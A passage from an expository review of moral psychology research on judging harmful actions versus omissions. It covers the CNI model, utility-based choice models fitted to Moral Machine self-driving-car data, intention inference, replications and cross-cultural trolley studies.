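Baron and Goodwin argued that reversing the order could also change conclusions about groups, and reported that it did so for gender. Gawronski and colleagues pointed out that this analysis had used process dissociation instead of the CNI model. With the CNI model, 21 of the 24 group comparisons gave the same result for statistical significance in both orders, and none changed direction. Baron and Goodwin accepted the correction but noted that other data might give different results.

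The group comparisons therefore seem safe from this objection, but comparisons between C and N are not. In the first study, women had an N of 0.33 and a C of 0.22 with consequences first, and an N of 0.25 and a C of 0.29 with norms first. We can't conclude from such numbers that women care more about norms than about consequences.

In a tree of this kind, a single consideration also decides each answer, whereas in models that add utilities a strong reason can outweigh a weak one. Baron and Goodwin thought it more realistic that people weigh both sides until one is far enough ahead. They noted that if a norm sometimes made people ignore the numbers completely, people should sometimes refuse to sacrifice one person no matter how many others it would save, but they hardly ever do.

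### Letting people skip

The equations use the same N for forbidden and required acts, and the same C in all four versions. Baron and Goodwin doubted that either was constant, but four proportions are too few to estimate six separate values. *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer) solved this by letting people skip a dilemma when they were undecided. Three possible answers in four versions give eight independent proportions, enough to estimate four values of C, two of N, one of I and a new parameter, S, for skipping.

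In two experiments, with 486 and 1,040 people, the model with eight parameters predicted answers better than the one with four, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. Both of the original assumptions therefore appear to be false. In the first experiment, however, N was 0.16 higher when the norm required action (95% interval 0.04 to 0.27), the opposite of what Baron and Goodwin had predicted.

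Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer suggest that asking whether to stop a plan hints that something is wrong with it. Their wording may also have made stopping it easier, since you could veto the plan, whereas in the original vaccine dilemma you had to report a colleague to the health department. The result shows that a norm requiring action need not be weaker in such dilemmas than one forbidding it, but not that people think failing to prevent a killing is as bad as killing.

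C, the model's measure of sensitivity to consequences, was close to zero when a norm required an act with the worse outcome. To favour the better outcome in that version of the dilemma, people had to say that it was *not* acceptable to veto a harmful plan, and the double negative may have confused them.

The practical effect was modest, since the models with four and eight parameters gave roughly similar averages and correlations, including the negative links between psychopathy and C, N and I. But the gender differences disappeared when Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer took psychopathy scores into account. Men scored higher on psychopathy, which statistically explained their lower N and I.

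Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer revised the model again in *Norm conflicts and morality* (2026). In the original tree, consequences determine the response whenever they come into play, so the model cannot represent a person who feels torn between the outcome and the norm. The revision adds a stage for dilemmas where the two conflict. People may notice the conflict and then either resolve it or skip the dilemma. If they resolve it, they choose according to the consequences with probability C/(C + N). With the values used earlier, this is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

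They also rewrote the dilemmas to meet some of the objections. In each dilemma, one person's death now either saves five people or spares them something trivial. Where a norm requires action, an assistant has already started the plan, assuming you would want it, so you can reverse it without defying a colleague or a superior. Each dilemma also has two versions, one in which the death is a means and one in which it is a side effect. The original set mixed these two types.

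In one experiment, 1,013 people rated how torn they felt on a seven-point scale. The average was about two points higher when the norm and the outcome conflicted. The new model predicted their answers better than the 2024 version did. But its estimate of how often each person noticed a conflict correlated only weakly with how much more torn that person felt in dilemmas with a conflict (0.34 among people encouraged to skip when undecided, and 0.13 among people discouraged from skipping).

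## Adding principles to a utility model of choice, 2015 to 2020

A choice model counts every consideration at once, unlike the CNI model. It assigns each option a value and uses the difference between the values to calculate the probability of choosing each one. Economists and psychologists had used such models for decades. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups fitted them to moral dilemmas, adding terms for principles such as a rule against causing harm by action.

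### From utilities to probabilities

Imagine a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it will kill the people ahead, and if it swerves, it will kill the people in the other lane. The simplest choice model values each side of the road by adding up the utilities of the people on it:

v = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + …

Here l₁ is the number of people of one type on that side, such as girls or elderly men, and u₁ is the utility of saving one of them. A logistic rule then gives the probability of saving the people on the left:

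P(save left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = v(left) − v(right)

When both sides have the same value, the probability of choosing the left side is 0.5. It rises to 0.73 when the left side is worth 1 more and to 0.95 when it is worth 3 more. If everyone has the same utility, the model describes people who follow utilitarian aggregation but sometimes depart from it.

A principle enters as an indicator, f, which is 1 if the principle applies to a side and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight, λ, for how much the principle matters:

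v = u₁l₁ + u₂l₂ + … + λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …

For a rule against swerving, f is 1 for the side that the car can save only by swerving. The rule's λ is negative, so it works as a penalty.

Suppose saving a person is worth 0.7 and the penalty for swerving is 1.0. Without the penalty, swerving, which saves two people but kills one, is better by 0.7, and people choose it with probability 0.67. With the penalty, it is worse by 0.3, and the probability falls to 0.43. Now suppose the car can save the two only by using the one person's body to stop, and using someone as a means adds a further penalty of 1.5.

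| Swerving saves | Utilities only | With the swerve penalty | With both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people instead of one | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Five people instead of one | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The size of a penalty divided by the utility of one life is the number of extra lives needed to offset the principle. The swerve penalty is worth 1.0/0.7, or about 1.4 lives, so most people won't swerve to save one extra person but will to save two. Both penalties together are worth about 3.6 lives, so a net gain of four lives only just outweighs them.

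This ratio is easier to interpret than the weights, because the weights also reflect how consistently people choose. If all the weights doubled, the swerve penalty would still be worth 1.4 lives, but the probability of swerving to save five instead of one would rise from 0.86 to 0.97.

Someone who obeys an absolute ban never swerves, however many lives it would save. No finite penalty λ can represent this, because the probability of swerving approaches 1 as the number of lives saved grows. In practice, a ban and a finite penalty can be hard to tell apart. With a penalty of 7, people would swerve to save five instead of one only about 1% of the time, as if they were obeying a ban, but they would almost always swerve to save 21 instead of one.

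An average can also hide that some people refuse to swerve however many lives it would save. If a fifth of people never swerve and the rest consider only the number of lives, giving each a weight of 0.7, about 75% of them all would swerve to save five instead of one. A single formula for the whole group could match that figure with a swerve penalty of about 1.7, but it would wrongly predict that nearly everyone would swerve to save a hundred.

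### The Moral Machine

Estimating such weights requires many decisions about many combinations of people. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other universities launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

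A session consists of 13 dilemmas. In each, the visitor chooses which of two groups dies. Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters, including doctors, criminals, babies, dogs and cats. Two dilemmas focus on each of six factors: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The remaining dilemma is entirely random. The program also randomly varies which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

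Because the program varies these features independently, the researchers could estimate the average effect of each. The estimate for age, for example, is the probability that players spare young characters minus the probability that they spare older ones. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, give the figures:

| Preference for sparing | Difference in probability |
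|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over less fit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Those who live if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.06 means players kept the car on course about 53% of the time and made it swerve about 47%. This looks like very weak evidence for the act–omission asymmetry. According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, many moral philosophers draw a stronger distinction between action and inaction than the players did.

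However, the Moral Machine does not offer a clear choice between doing and allowing harm. The car resembles the driver in Foot's tram case more than Thomson's bystander, since it will run someone over even if it stays on course. Foot would therefore have expected little preference for staying on course, and someone who accepts her distinction could easily swerve to save the larger group. Players were also advising a machine, which may differ from deciding whether to turn the wheel themselves.

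The players chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Those who completed the optional survey were mostly men, mostly in their twenties and thirties, and mostly college-educated. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, sex, income and education, the effects kept their direction and order, except for the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. Reweighting cannot correct for other differences between people who enjoy such a game and people who don't. Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that nobody knows how preferences in an online game translate into behaviour.

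### Two principles against a neural network

In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) fitted choice models to 12,478,340 of these decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their longer version of the work, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), used 15,226,477 decisions and improved the models over more rounds. It appeared in a journal in 2020.

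In both versions, they fitted each model to about 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. They also trained a neural network on the same information to see how well a flexible program with no moral theory could predict the answers. The table shows the proportion of the remaining decisions each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Shorter version | Longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Same utility for every character | 0.571 | – |
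| One utility for humans, another for animals | 0.630 | – |
| Two principles, no utilities | – | 0.630 |
| A separate utility for each type of character ("Utilitarian") | 0.732 | 0.719 |
| Utilities and two principles ("Hybrid") | 0.763 | 0.756 |
| The same, plus six types of dilemma | 0.771 | 0.760 |
| Final model | – | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.774 | 0.768 |

The model called "Utilitarian" is utilitarian only in that it adds things up. It allows people to value a doctor's life above a homeless person's, whether or not saving the doctor would do more good. The model closest to ordinary utilitarian aggregation, which counts every life equally, did little better than chance, partly because most of the dilemmas are between groups of equal size, where the number of lives doesn't favor either option.

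Adding two principles to the utilities raised accuracy from 0.719 to 0.756 in the longer version. One principle penalised a side if saving it meant swerving, and the other penalised it if its pedestrians were crossing illegally. Agrawal and his co-authors added both at once, so the improvement of 3.7 percentage points does not measure the effect of the swerve penalty alone. Most of the improvement probably came from the crossing penalty, because in the Moral Machine data as a whole, the average effect of crossing legally was nearly six times that of staying on course.

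No model could get every answer right, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Someone who already knew how the majority had answered each one, and always predicted that answer, would be right 80.4% of the time. The distance from a coin toss to that ceiling is about 30 points. The utilities alone cover 72% of it, the hybrid model 84% and the final model 88%. (The true ceiling is probably a little lower, since the 80.4% comes from data that already contain the answers.)

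### How the network found what was missing

Researchers usually improve a model by examining its largest errors, but in a large dataset many of these come from flukes in the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. Of 649 players, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, compared with between 11% and 26% in 44 similar dilemmas. The choice model had predicted 11.5% for this dilemma and the neural network 16.8%, so the fault was almost certainly in the data.

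A formula explains why this happens. Let y be the recorded answer, f(x) people's true tendency in dilemma x, and g(x) the choice model's prediction. Then, on average,

(y − g(x))² = (f(x) − g(x))² + noise

Agrawal and colleagues wanted to find cases where f and g differ, but noise in the answers can hide them. With enough data, a neural network's predictions come closer to f than the raw answers do, so the researchers looked for dilemmas where the choice model disagreed with the network. They called this scientific regret minimisation because it counts only the errors that a better model could have avoided.

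Some of the largest disagreements involved a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. When the human was a pregnant woman and the animal a cat, 78% of players saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted only 41%, because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and a cat. The researchers added a rule that favours humans in any dilemma between humans and animals. They found a similar problem with age and added a rule for it, as well as rules for the other types of dilemma.

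They call these rules deontological, which goes further than the evidence. A utilitarian could also save the woman whether or not she was jaywalking. The improvement shows that fixed utilities and two fixed penalties don't describe people's answers well enough, but it doesn't show that the model needed a moral rule that ignores consequences. People might instead compare lives in a way that a simple sum can't represent.

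Later rounds added more categories, such as pregnant women versus other people, and combinations of two or three features. The final model matched the network's accuracy, and anyone can read what each of its terms means, which is an advantage over a network with more than 3,000 parameters. But it needed more than 200 weights, up from 22 in the hybrid model, to gain 1.2 percentage points in accuracy. A list that long seems unlikely to be the set of principles people hold.

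### When the penalty depends on the victims

In an additive model, anything both sides share cancels out, so adding a woman to each side should not change the choice between a girl and an old woman. In the Moral Machine data it usually didn't, but it did when the girl was crossing illegally. With the car heading for the girl, 66% of players saved her when she was alone and 53% when she was with a woman. Agrawal and his co-authors suggest that players excused a child for jaywalking but not an adult.

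They tested this in a new experiment and found a significant difference in three of the four cases where they expected one. But in the experiment's supplementary table, the children do better with an adult beside them. Either the column labels are the wrong way round or the effect reversed. Another of their findings is more secure. With the car heading for the human and no crossing signal, 68% of people in the new experiment saved a criminal rather than a dog, compared with 85% who saved an ordinary man.

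The penalty for swerving also changes from one dilemma to another. The percentages that Agrawal and his co-authors published allow a rough calculation. With no crossing signal, 51% of players saved a woman rather than a man when this meant swerving, and 81% did when it meant staying on course. The logistic rule turns a probability p back into a difference in value by ln(p/(1 − p)), so

preference for the woman − swerve penalty = ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04

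preference for the woman + swerve penalty = ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45

Both the preference and the penalty are therefore about 0.7. The same calculation for three other pairs gives these results:

| Choice | Saved by swerving | Saved by staying on course | Preference | Swerve penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man rather than dog | 79% | 83% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Boy rather than old man | 83% | 93% | 2.1 | 0.5 |
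| Woman rather than man | 51% | 81% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Male athlete rather than large man | 45% | 82% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The penalty for swerving is largest where players had only a weak preference between the victims. When choosing between a woman and a man, they kept the car on course 65% of the time, compared with 53% overall. If people simply subtracted a fixed amount for swerving, the last column would show the same number in every row.

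Differences between people could produce some of this variation. People who would always save a human over a dog give the same answer whichever way the car is heading. The more of them there are, the smaller the average penalty looks, even if everyone else dislikes swerving just as much.

Another explanation is that many players didn't want to choose by sex or fitness. They couldn't say so in the Moral Machine, but they could follow the rule of always leaving the car on course. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the two-option format had produced much of the apparent preference for treating lives unequally. In their second study, with 843 Americans, 61% wanted cars to treat young and old equally when given that option, and 39% wanted cars to save the young. Only 18% chose equal treatment over saving more lives.

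Awad and colleagues replied that players could use sliders to correct a summary of their preferences, and that the strong preferences remained after these corrections. But Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair point out that players may have been reluctant to contradict the choices they had just made. "Equal treatment" is also vague, since it could mean tossing a coin or ignoring who the victims are.

In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) asked 102 people how to program a car that must hit one of two people who differed in age, sex or status. Participants could choose which person the car would hit, or they could choose a specific third option, an impartial rule. In different versions, the rule was inaction, random choice or alternating between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the rule 76% of the time when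 it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. They chose it most often when the victims differed in sex (90%) and least often when the victims differed in age (41%).

The swerve penalty calculated above is also larger for sex than for age. This fits the idea that players stayed on course to avoid choosing between people. If so, the penalty partly reflects that avoidance, and not only how much worse they think it is to kill by action. Someone who considers swerving and staying on course equally bad could still leave the car alone to avoid deciding whether a man's life or a woman's is worth more.

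### Weights for one person

A model of average answers gives the same result whether everyone is torn or half the population always swerves and half never does. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, therefore estimated separate weights for each player. But a player who completes one session makes only 13 decisions, too few to estimate a dozen or more weights reliably.

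Their solution was to let the players inform one another. They assumed that each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution around the average of that person's group, such as a country:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ_group)

Here wᵢ is the list of person i's weights, w_group contains the group's average weights, and Σ_group describes how much members differ and which weights are correlated. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a player's choices about infants help predict that player's choices about pregnant women. The model estimates individual and group weights at the same time.

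If a player keeps the car on course in all of the first eight dilemmas, those answers alone fit any sufficiently large penalty for swerving, even an infinite one. A model that also uses data from other players estimates a large but finite penalty, and revises it if the player later swerves. This usually improves predictions, but it assumes that nobody follows an absolute ban on swerving, so a player who does would be treated as having an unusually large penalty.

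To test the model, Kim and colleagues used data from 10,000 players who had each made 13 decisions. They fitted it to the first eight decisions of up to 128 players at a time, then used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy improved as they added players. A model that treated players as unrelated could not improve with more players, and models with a single set of weights for everybody did worse because they ignored individual differences. In a sample of 1,727 Americans, players also took longer over dilemmas where the model estimated their probability of swerving at close to 0.5. Since the researchers had not used response times to fit the model, this is some evidence that its estimated values correspond to how difficult people found the choice.

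### Working out an intention

A program can set the indicator for swerving from the car's movements alone, but the intention principle also requires information about motive. In Thomson's loop case, the bystander does exactly what he does in the ordinary switch case, and one man dies in both, so the model has to infer why he threw the switch to decide whether f should be 1.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, proposed a way to calculate this. They draw the decision as a diagram that shows which events cause which others and how much utility each outcome has for the agent. Throwing a switch also has a small cost, so that the agent won't do it for no reason. The calculation has three steps:

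1. Find the plan that gives the agent the most utility, and list what the agent can foresee happening.
2. Remove one of those foreseen events from the diagram and find the best plan again.
3. If the best plan has changed, the agent intended that event. If it is still the same, the event was a side effect.

In the ordinary switch case, saving the five is worth 5 and the man's death is worth −1, so the agent throws the switch. The agent would still throw it if the man were not on the side track, so his death is a side effect. Saving the five is intended, because the agent would have no reason to throw the switch if they were not on the main track. In the loop case, the trolley would carry on and kill the five if it did not hit the man, so the agent must intend to hit him for the switch to achieve anything.

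Under the model, the agent does not intend to *kill* him, since the plan would work just as well if he survived. Foot's cavers make the same excuse, which Quinn does not accept in his version of double effect. Anyone modelling the intention principle has to decide whether to accept it before applying a penalty.

Intentions can also extend beyond the present action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a trolley heading towards one person. One switch sends it onto a side track with five people, and a second can send it from there onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch is reasonable only if the person plans to throw the second as well. An indicator attached to the first action alone would not represent that plan.

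Observers, moreover, don't know what an agent wants, so they have to infer it. If Hank turns a trolley away from one stranger and towards two, he may want the two dead. If the person he saves is his brother, he probably just loves his brother. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use Bayes' rule to weigh these possibilities. As a simplified example, suppose that one person in ten would like to kill as many people as possible, and that the others would turn a trolley from one stranger towards two only 5% of the time, by mistake. The probability that Hank is a killer is then

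0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.69

If he had turned the trolley away from five people and towards one, he would look much less suspicious, because a killer would have let it hit the five.

In the last step, the model combines the suspected intention with the number of lives:

permissibility = 0.8 × (score for intention) + 0.2 × (score for lives)

Each permissibility score comes from a logistic curve and lies between 0 and 1. With the published settings, the score is 0.13 for a 69% chance that Hank meant harm and a net loss of one life, and 0.85 for a 3% chance that he did and a net gain of four lives.

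To test the model, the researchers asked 100 people about 11 versions of the switch case, with one, two or five strangers or Hank's brother on each track. They said whether it was permissible for Hank to throw the switch, whether he did it in order to kill or to save, and what he probably believed about the value of loved ones. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97.

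The fit is impressive, though the researchers had adjusted several of the model's settings to these same answers. The experiment shows that people infer malice from unfavourable numbers and condemn it. It did not test the difference between means and side effects, the usual point of dispute over double effect, because all 11 versions had the ordinary side track, where nobody's death is a means of saving anyone. For that difference, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that people approve less of throwing the switch in the loop case.

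The two approaches can be combined by replacing the 0 or 1 in the additive formula with a model's calculated probability that the agent intends harm. With the invented penalty of 1.5 for using someone as a means, a 20% probability would reduce the value of the action by 0.3. The real penalty cannot be estimated from the Moral Machine data, because none of its scenarios involve using someone's body to stop a car.

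### What a good fit can show

A choice model can predict people's answers accurately without showing why they give them. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die, someone who sees swerving as more of a cause, and someone who doesn't want to choose between a man and a woman can all have the same λ. Even the theory that people learn an aversion to particular actions leads to a weighted sum of outcomes and actions. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the dilemma in a way that affects only one of them, as Paulo and his co-authors did by offering an impartial option.

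Predicting what people will say is also different from discovering what they ought to do. Three members of the Moral Machine team later helped design a system that would use players' votes to make ethical decisions. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects that comparing a program's choices with survey answers measures only how closely the program agrees with the respondents. A negative λ means that people penalise swerving. Singer and Quinn could both accept that people do this and still disagree about whether they should.

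More recent work tests an assumption behind all these models, that each option has a single value. If it does, someone who usually prefers A to B and B to C should also usually prefer A to C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies this test to AI systems that generate text. The systems choose military targets, and each choice violates one of two moral principles. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and a system answering at random would have a 7!/2²¹ chance, or about 0.2%, of producing a consistent ranking. Some systems' choices lacked the structure that the researchers consider necessary for judging moral competence. A choice model fitted to inconsistent answers would still produce a weight for each principle, but the weights would not describe stable priorities.

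## Repeating the tests: replications, other cultures and language models, 2010 to 2026

Most of what psychologists know about judgements of action and omission comes from American students and visitors to English-language websites, and some of the best-known results come from only a few dozen people. Since 2010 researchers have repeated the classic tests with larger samples, run them in villages in Mexico and Nicaragua, and asked AI systems similar questions.

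### One ending each

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated Spranca and colleagues' first experiment. In its stories, a tennis player either recommends the salad dressing or keeps quiet, and a witness either lies to the police or tells them nothing. The researchers registered their predictions in advance and recruited 313 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants had to answer five questions about each story correctly before they could rate it.

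The main change was that each person read only one ending of each story. Spranca and colleagues had shown everyone all the endings, and critics of the early research suspected that the asymmetry depended on people seeing them all. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people's ratings were when the character acted than when the character did nothing.

| Rating | Tennis player | Witness |
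|---|---|---|
| Immorality | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Compensation for the victim | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Understood the effect on the victim | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Intended the effect | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Regrets the behaviour | −0.18 | −0.26 |

So people judge the action more harshly even when they do not see the endings side by side. A difference of 0.45 is moderate. If the ratings follow a bell curve, then about 62% of the time a randomly chosen person who read about John recommending the dressing would give a harsher rating than one who read about him keeping quiet.

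But showing people one ending brings back a problem that Spranca and colleagues had tried to remove. People thought that Ellen, the witness, had a much stronger intention to harm the innocent driver when she lied than when she said nothing, and some of the extra condemnation may come from this difference. The replication is therefore good evidence for the act–omission asymmetry, but weaker evidence for omission bias in Baron's sense, which requires equal intentions. The original design gives omission bias in this sense some support, because it did more to equalise the intentions and produced the same result.

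The third row of the table measures foresight, although Jamison and colleagues describe it as a measure of causality. The question was whether the character understood that the behaviour would affect the victim. Someone could think John caused nothing by keeping quiet and still agree that he knew what would happen. So the small differences in that row do not count against the theory that people excuse omissions because omissions seem to cause less.

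Cushman and Young also used that theory to predict a larger asymmetry for punishment than for wrongness. Here the gap in compensation was larger than the gap in immorality for the tennis player, but smaller for the witness. Compensation is not quite the same as punishment, so this is only weak evidence that the earlier pattern may not be general.

The most surprising result is that people expected slightly less regret after an action than after an omission, whereas in the shareholder story they expected more. One difference is that George, the shareholder, never wanted to lose money, while John wanted Ivan to get a stomach ache. Jamison and colleagues suggest that people may have imagined John regretting that he hadn't done more to win. Alternatively, people may be unwilling to credit someone with remorse if they condemn him. People who rated a character as more immoral did expect less regret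 from him, which fits the second explanation. Either way, expecting more regret for the actions cannot explain why these participants condemned them.

The replication also tested whether people judge a plan more harshly when it succeeds. People rated Ellen as more immoral if the police charged the wrong driver, by 0.40 standard deviations, but whether John won the match made little difference to his rating (0.11). In the original experiment, only a few people had judged the two outcomes differently, perhaps because they could see that the behaviour was identical.

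Everyone read the tennis story first, so a person's answers about Ellen could reflect a comparison with John. Only the first column of the table is free of this problem, but the asymmetry in immorality is nearly the same in both columns.

### An average with a wide margin

One meta-analysis of omission bias gave a much smaller estimate in its published version than in an early summary. That summary, Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, from a project that Feldman supervised, gives an average asymmetry of 0.80 standard deviations, or 0.74 with a different statistical model. In the version published in 2022, the average is 0.45, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Both versions cover 21 samples from 13 articles, so the drop probably reflects different choices about which effects to include and how to combine them.

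The interval is wide mainly because the studies disagree. Suppose each sample had 100 people, half of whom read about an action and half about an omission. Chance alone would make each result miss the true value by about 0.2. Averaging 21 such results would reduce the error to

0.2 / √21 ≈ 0.04

which gives an interval of about 0.09 on either side of the average. The published interval extends about 0.32 on either side. To produce one that wide, the results of the individual samples must vary with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. If they follow a bell curve around 0.45, about a quarter of them would show no asymmetry or the reverse. (This is only a rough calculation, because it gives every sample the same weight.)

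We therefore cannot predict the result in a new story from the average. The average's close match with Jamison and colleagues' result is also partly luck, since 0.2 or 0.7 would have been just as compatible with the interval.

The researchers looked for features that might explain the disagreement and found some signs that the asymmetry depends on how much responsibility the person's role carries, whether people judge themselves or others, the type of outcome and the design of the study. But the results changed with the statistical model, and 21 samples are too few to separate so many influences. The effect was clearly stronger in judgements of morality and blame than in decisions. This fits the earlier experiments, in which many people condemned the character who acted but few chose a more harmful omission themselves.

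Publication bias may also have exaggerated the asymmetry. If journals reject studies that find no asymmetry, the published ones will overstate it, especially the small ones, because a small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance. Tests for this pattern gave mixed results, with some signs of bias, though the asymmetry remained after most corrections. These tests have little power with so few studies. The preregistered replication is more reassuring, because its prediction and method were set before any data were collected.

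### The same order in 42 countries

The largest surveys outside the United States used trolley cases. The Moral Machine website had a "Classic" mode, separate from its dilemmas about self-driving cars, with Thomson's switch, loop and footbridge cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people who had judged all three, including at least 200 from each country. In every country, people were most willing to sacrifice one person to save five in the switch case, less willing in the loop case and least willing in the footbridge case. The averages across countries were 81%, 72% and 51%.

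Approval falls by 9 percentage points from the switch case to the loop case, and by another 21 points in the footbridge case. About 30% of the total drop therefore appears when the man is used to stop the trolley, and about 70% when he is pushed. Cushman and colleagues had found almost the same split with their boxcar stories in a sample of 332 people. But comparing the switch and loop cases is an imperfect test of the intention principle, because many people find it hard to say whether the bystander in the loop case intends the man's death.

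Among countries with large samples, the gap between switch and loop was fairly constant, while the gap between loop and footbridge varied more. People in these countries seem to object a little to using someone to save others, but how much more they object to pushing him depends on the country.

Overall willingness to sacrifice one person was lower in China and Japan than in the United States too, but these countries were at the extremes of their regions, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West. Awad and colleagues found that people accepted sacrifices more often in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations across 23 countries were between 0.56 and 0.67. Their explanation is that people distrust anyone who would sacrifice one person for five, and that a bad reputation does more harm where people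 cannot easily replace their friends. The correlation remained when they adjusted for wealth, religiosity and individualism, but it came mostly from differences among Asian countries, and only a few of those had data on relational mobility.

The participants had chosen to visit a popular website, and about a third were young, college-educated men. This may be one reason why half of the participants would push the man, while only 11% of Hauser and colleagues' participants had thought it permissible. It is better established that people consistently prefer sacrificing someone in the switch case to doing so in the footbridge case. According to *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, Bago and colleagues found this preference in all 45 countries they studied in a separate project.

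Awad and colleagues think that such a universal pattern is more likely to come from basic mental processes than from cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they offer no evidence for this inference. The objection is fair, since norms can be universal too. Parents in all 42 countries presumably teach their children not to push people, which would be enough to produce the kind of learned aversion that Cushman and Crockett described.

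These surveys provide almost no evidence about the action principle, because none of the three cases involves comparing a death by action with a death by omission. Many of the 81% who would throw the switch may still think killing is worse than letting die, but not by enough to outweigh four extra lives.

### Two villages where acting seemed no worse

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser made that comparison in a rural Maya community in Mexico and reported in 2010 that people there did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions. They did judge harm worse when it involved physical contact and used the victim as a means. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) also found no asymmetry between action and omission in an indigenous village in Nicaragua.

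The village has about 350 Mayangna and Miskito inhabitants, who mostly grow their own food. In the first of two studies, 95 adults said what they would do in a trolley case or in a version in which a cattle stampede is heading towards five men. A man can close a gate to send the cattle towards one man instead, or he can push someone off a fence into the gap to stop them. For the second study, Winking and Koster followed Abarbanell and Hauser's procedure. They added pairs of stories about acting and not acting, and asked how acceptable the behaviour was. People accepted sacrifices for the greater good more often than earlier samples in other countries had.

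Abarbanell and Hauser attributed the Maya result to the closeness of the community. In Haidt and Baron's experiments, participants judged harmful actions and omissions more similarly when the people involved were friends. Villagers who have known one another all their lives may imagine the characters in a story as neighbours, whom they would have a strong duty to help.

Life in the Nicaraguan village partly fits this explanation. Households take turns to work on communal projects, such as building the church, and pay a fine if they fail to contribute, so people are used to being accountable for what they don't do. But they also expect payment for helping one another with private tasks, and one man had to pay his brother to help him bury a cow.

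Winking and Koster had no firm prediction. The villagers' closeness suggested that they would accept sacrifices, but their limited schooling and respect for norms suggested the opposite. The researchers also mention that villagers are more familiar with death. About 96 per 1,000 children there die before the age of five, compared with 6.5 in the United States. The village and an American sample differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot reveal which difference matters.

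Finding no significant difference in a small community is also weak evidence that none exists. The 95 adults in the first study were about three-quarters of the village's adults, so the village had around 125. If all of them took part and each judged either an action or an omission, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. Most of Cushman and colleagues' action pairs had produced smaller effects. A weaker asymmetry could therefore exist undetected in both communities. Even so, two separate failures to find it are a reason to doubt that it is equally strong everywhere.

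Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues found that Yali participants in Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five. The researchers think many of them feared that the dead man's relatives would take revenge, which is common in Yali culture. Someone who refuses to act for that reason is weighing consequences, including further deaths that the researchers had left out of the story, but outsiders could easily mistake the refusal for obedience to a strict rule against killing.

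### Accidents and intentions

Anthropologists studying intention across cultures have usually compared deliberate harm with accidents and honest mistakes, whereas the trolley cases compare harm used as a means with harm that is a side effect.

*Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) reviews the largest experiment of this kind, published by Barrett and other colleagues in 2016. People in ten societies judged stories about theft, violence, forbidden food and a poisoned water supply. In one story, a man puts insecticide in the local water, either knowing it is poison or believing it is safe. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused such mistakes, but people in most of the other societies did not. In some societies, people thought a man who had harmed others by mistake was nearly or exactly as bad as one who had done so on purpose.

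Barrett and Saxe argue, using the same data, against dividing cultures into those that care about intentions and those that don't. The effect of intention varied about as much between types of offence as between societies. All ten societies also accepted some reasons for hitting a man, such as self-defence or the need to reach a dangerous fire, as at least a partial excuse.

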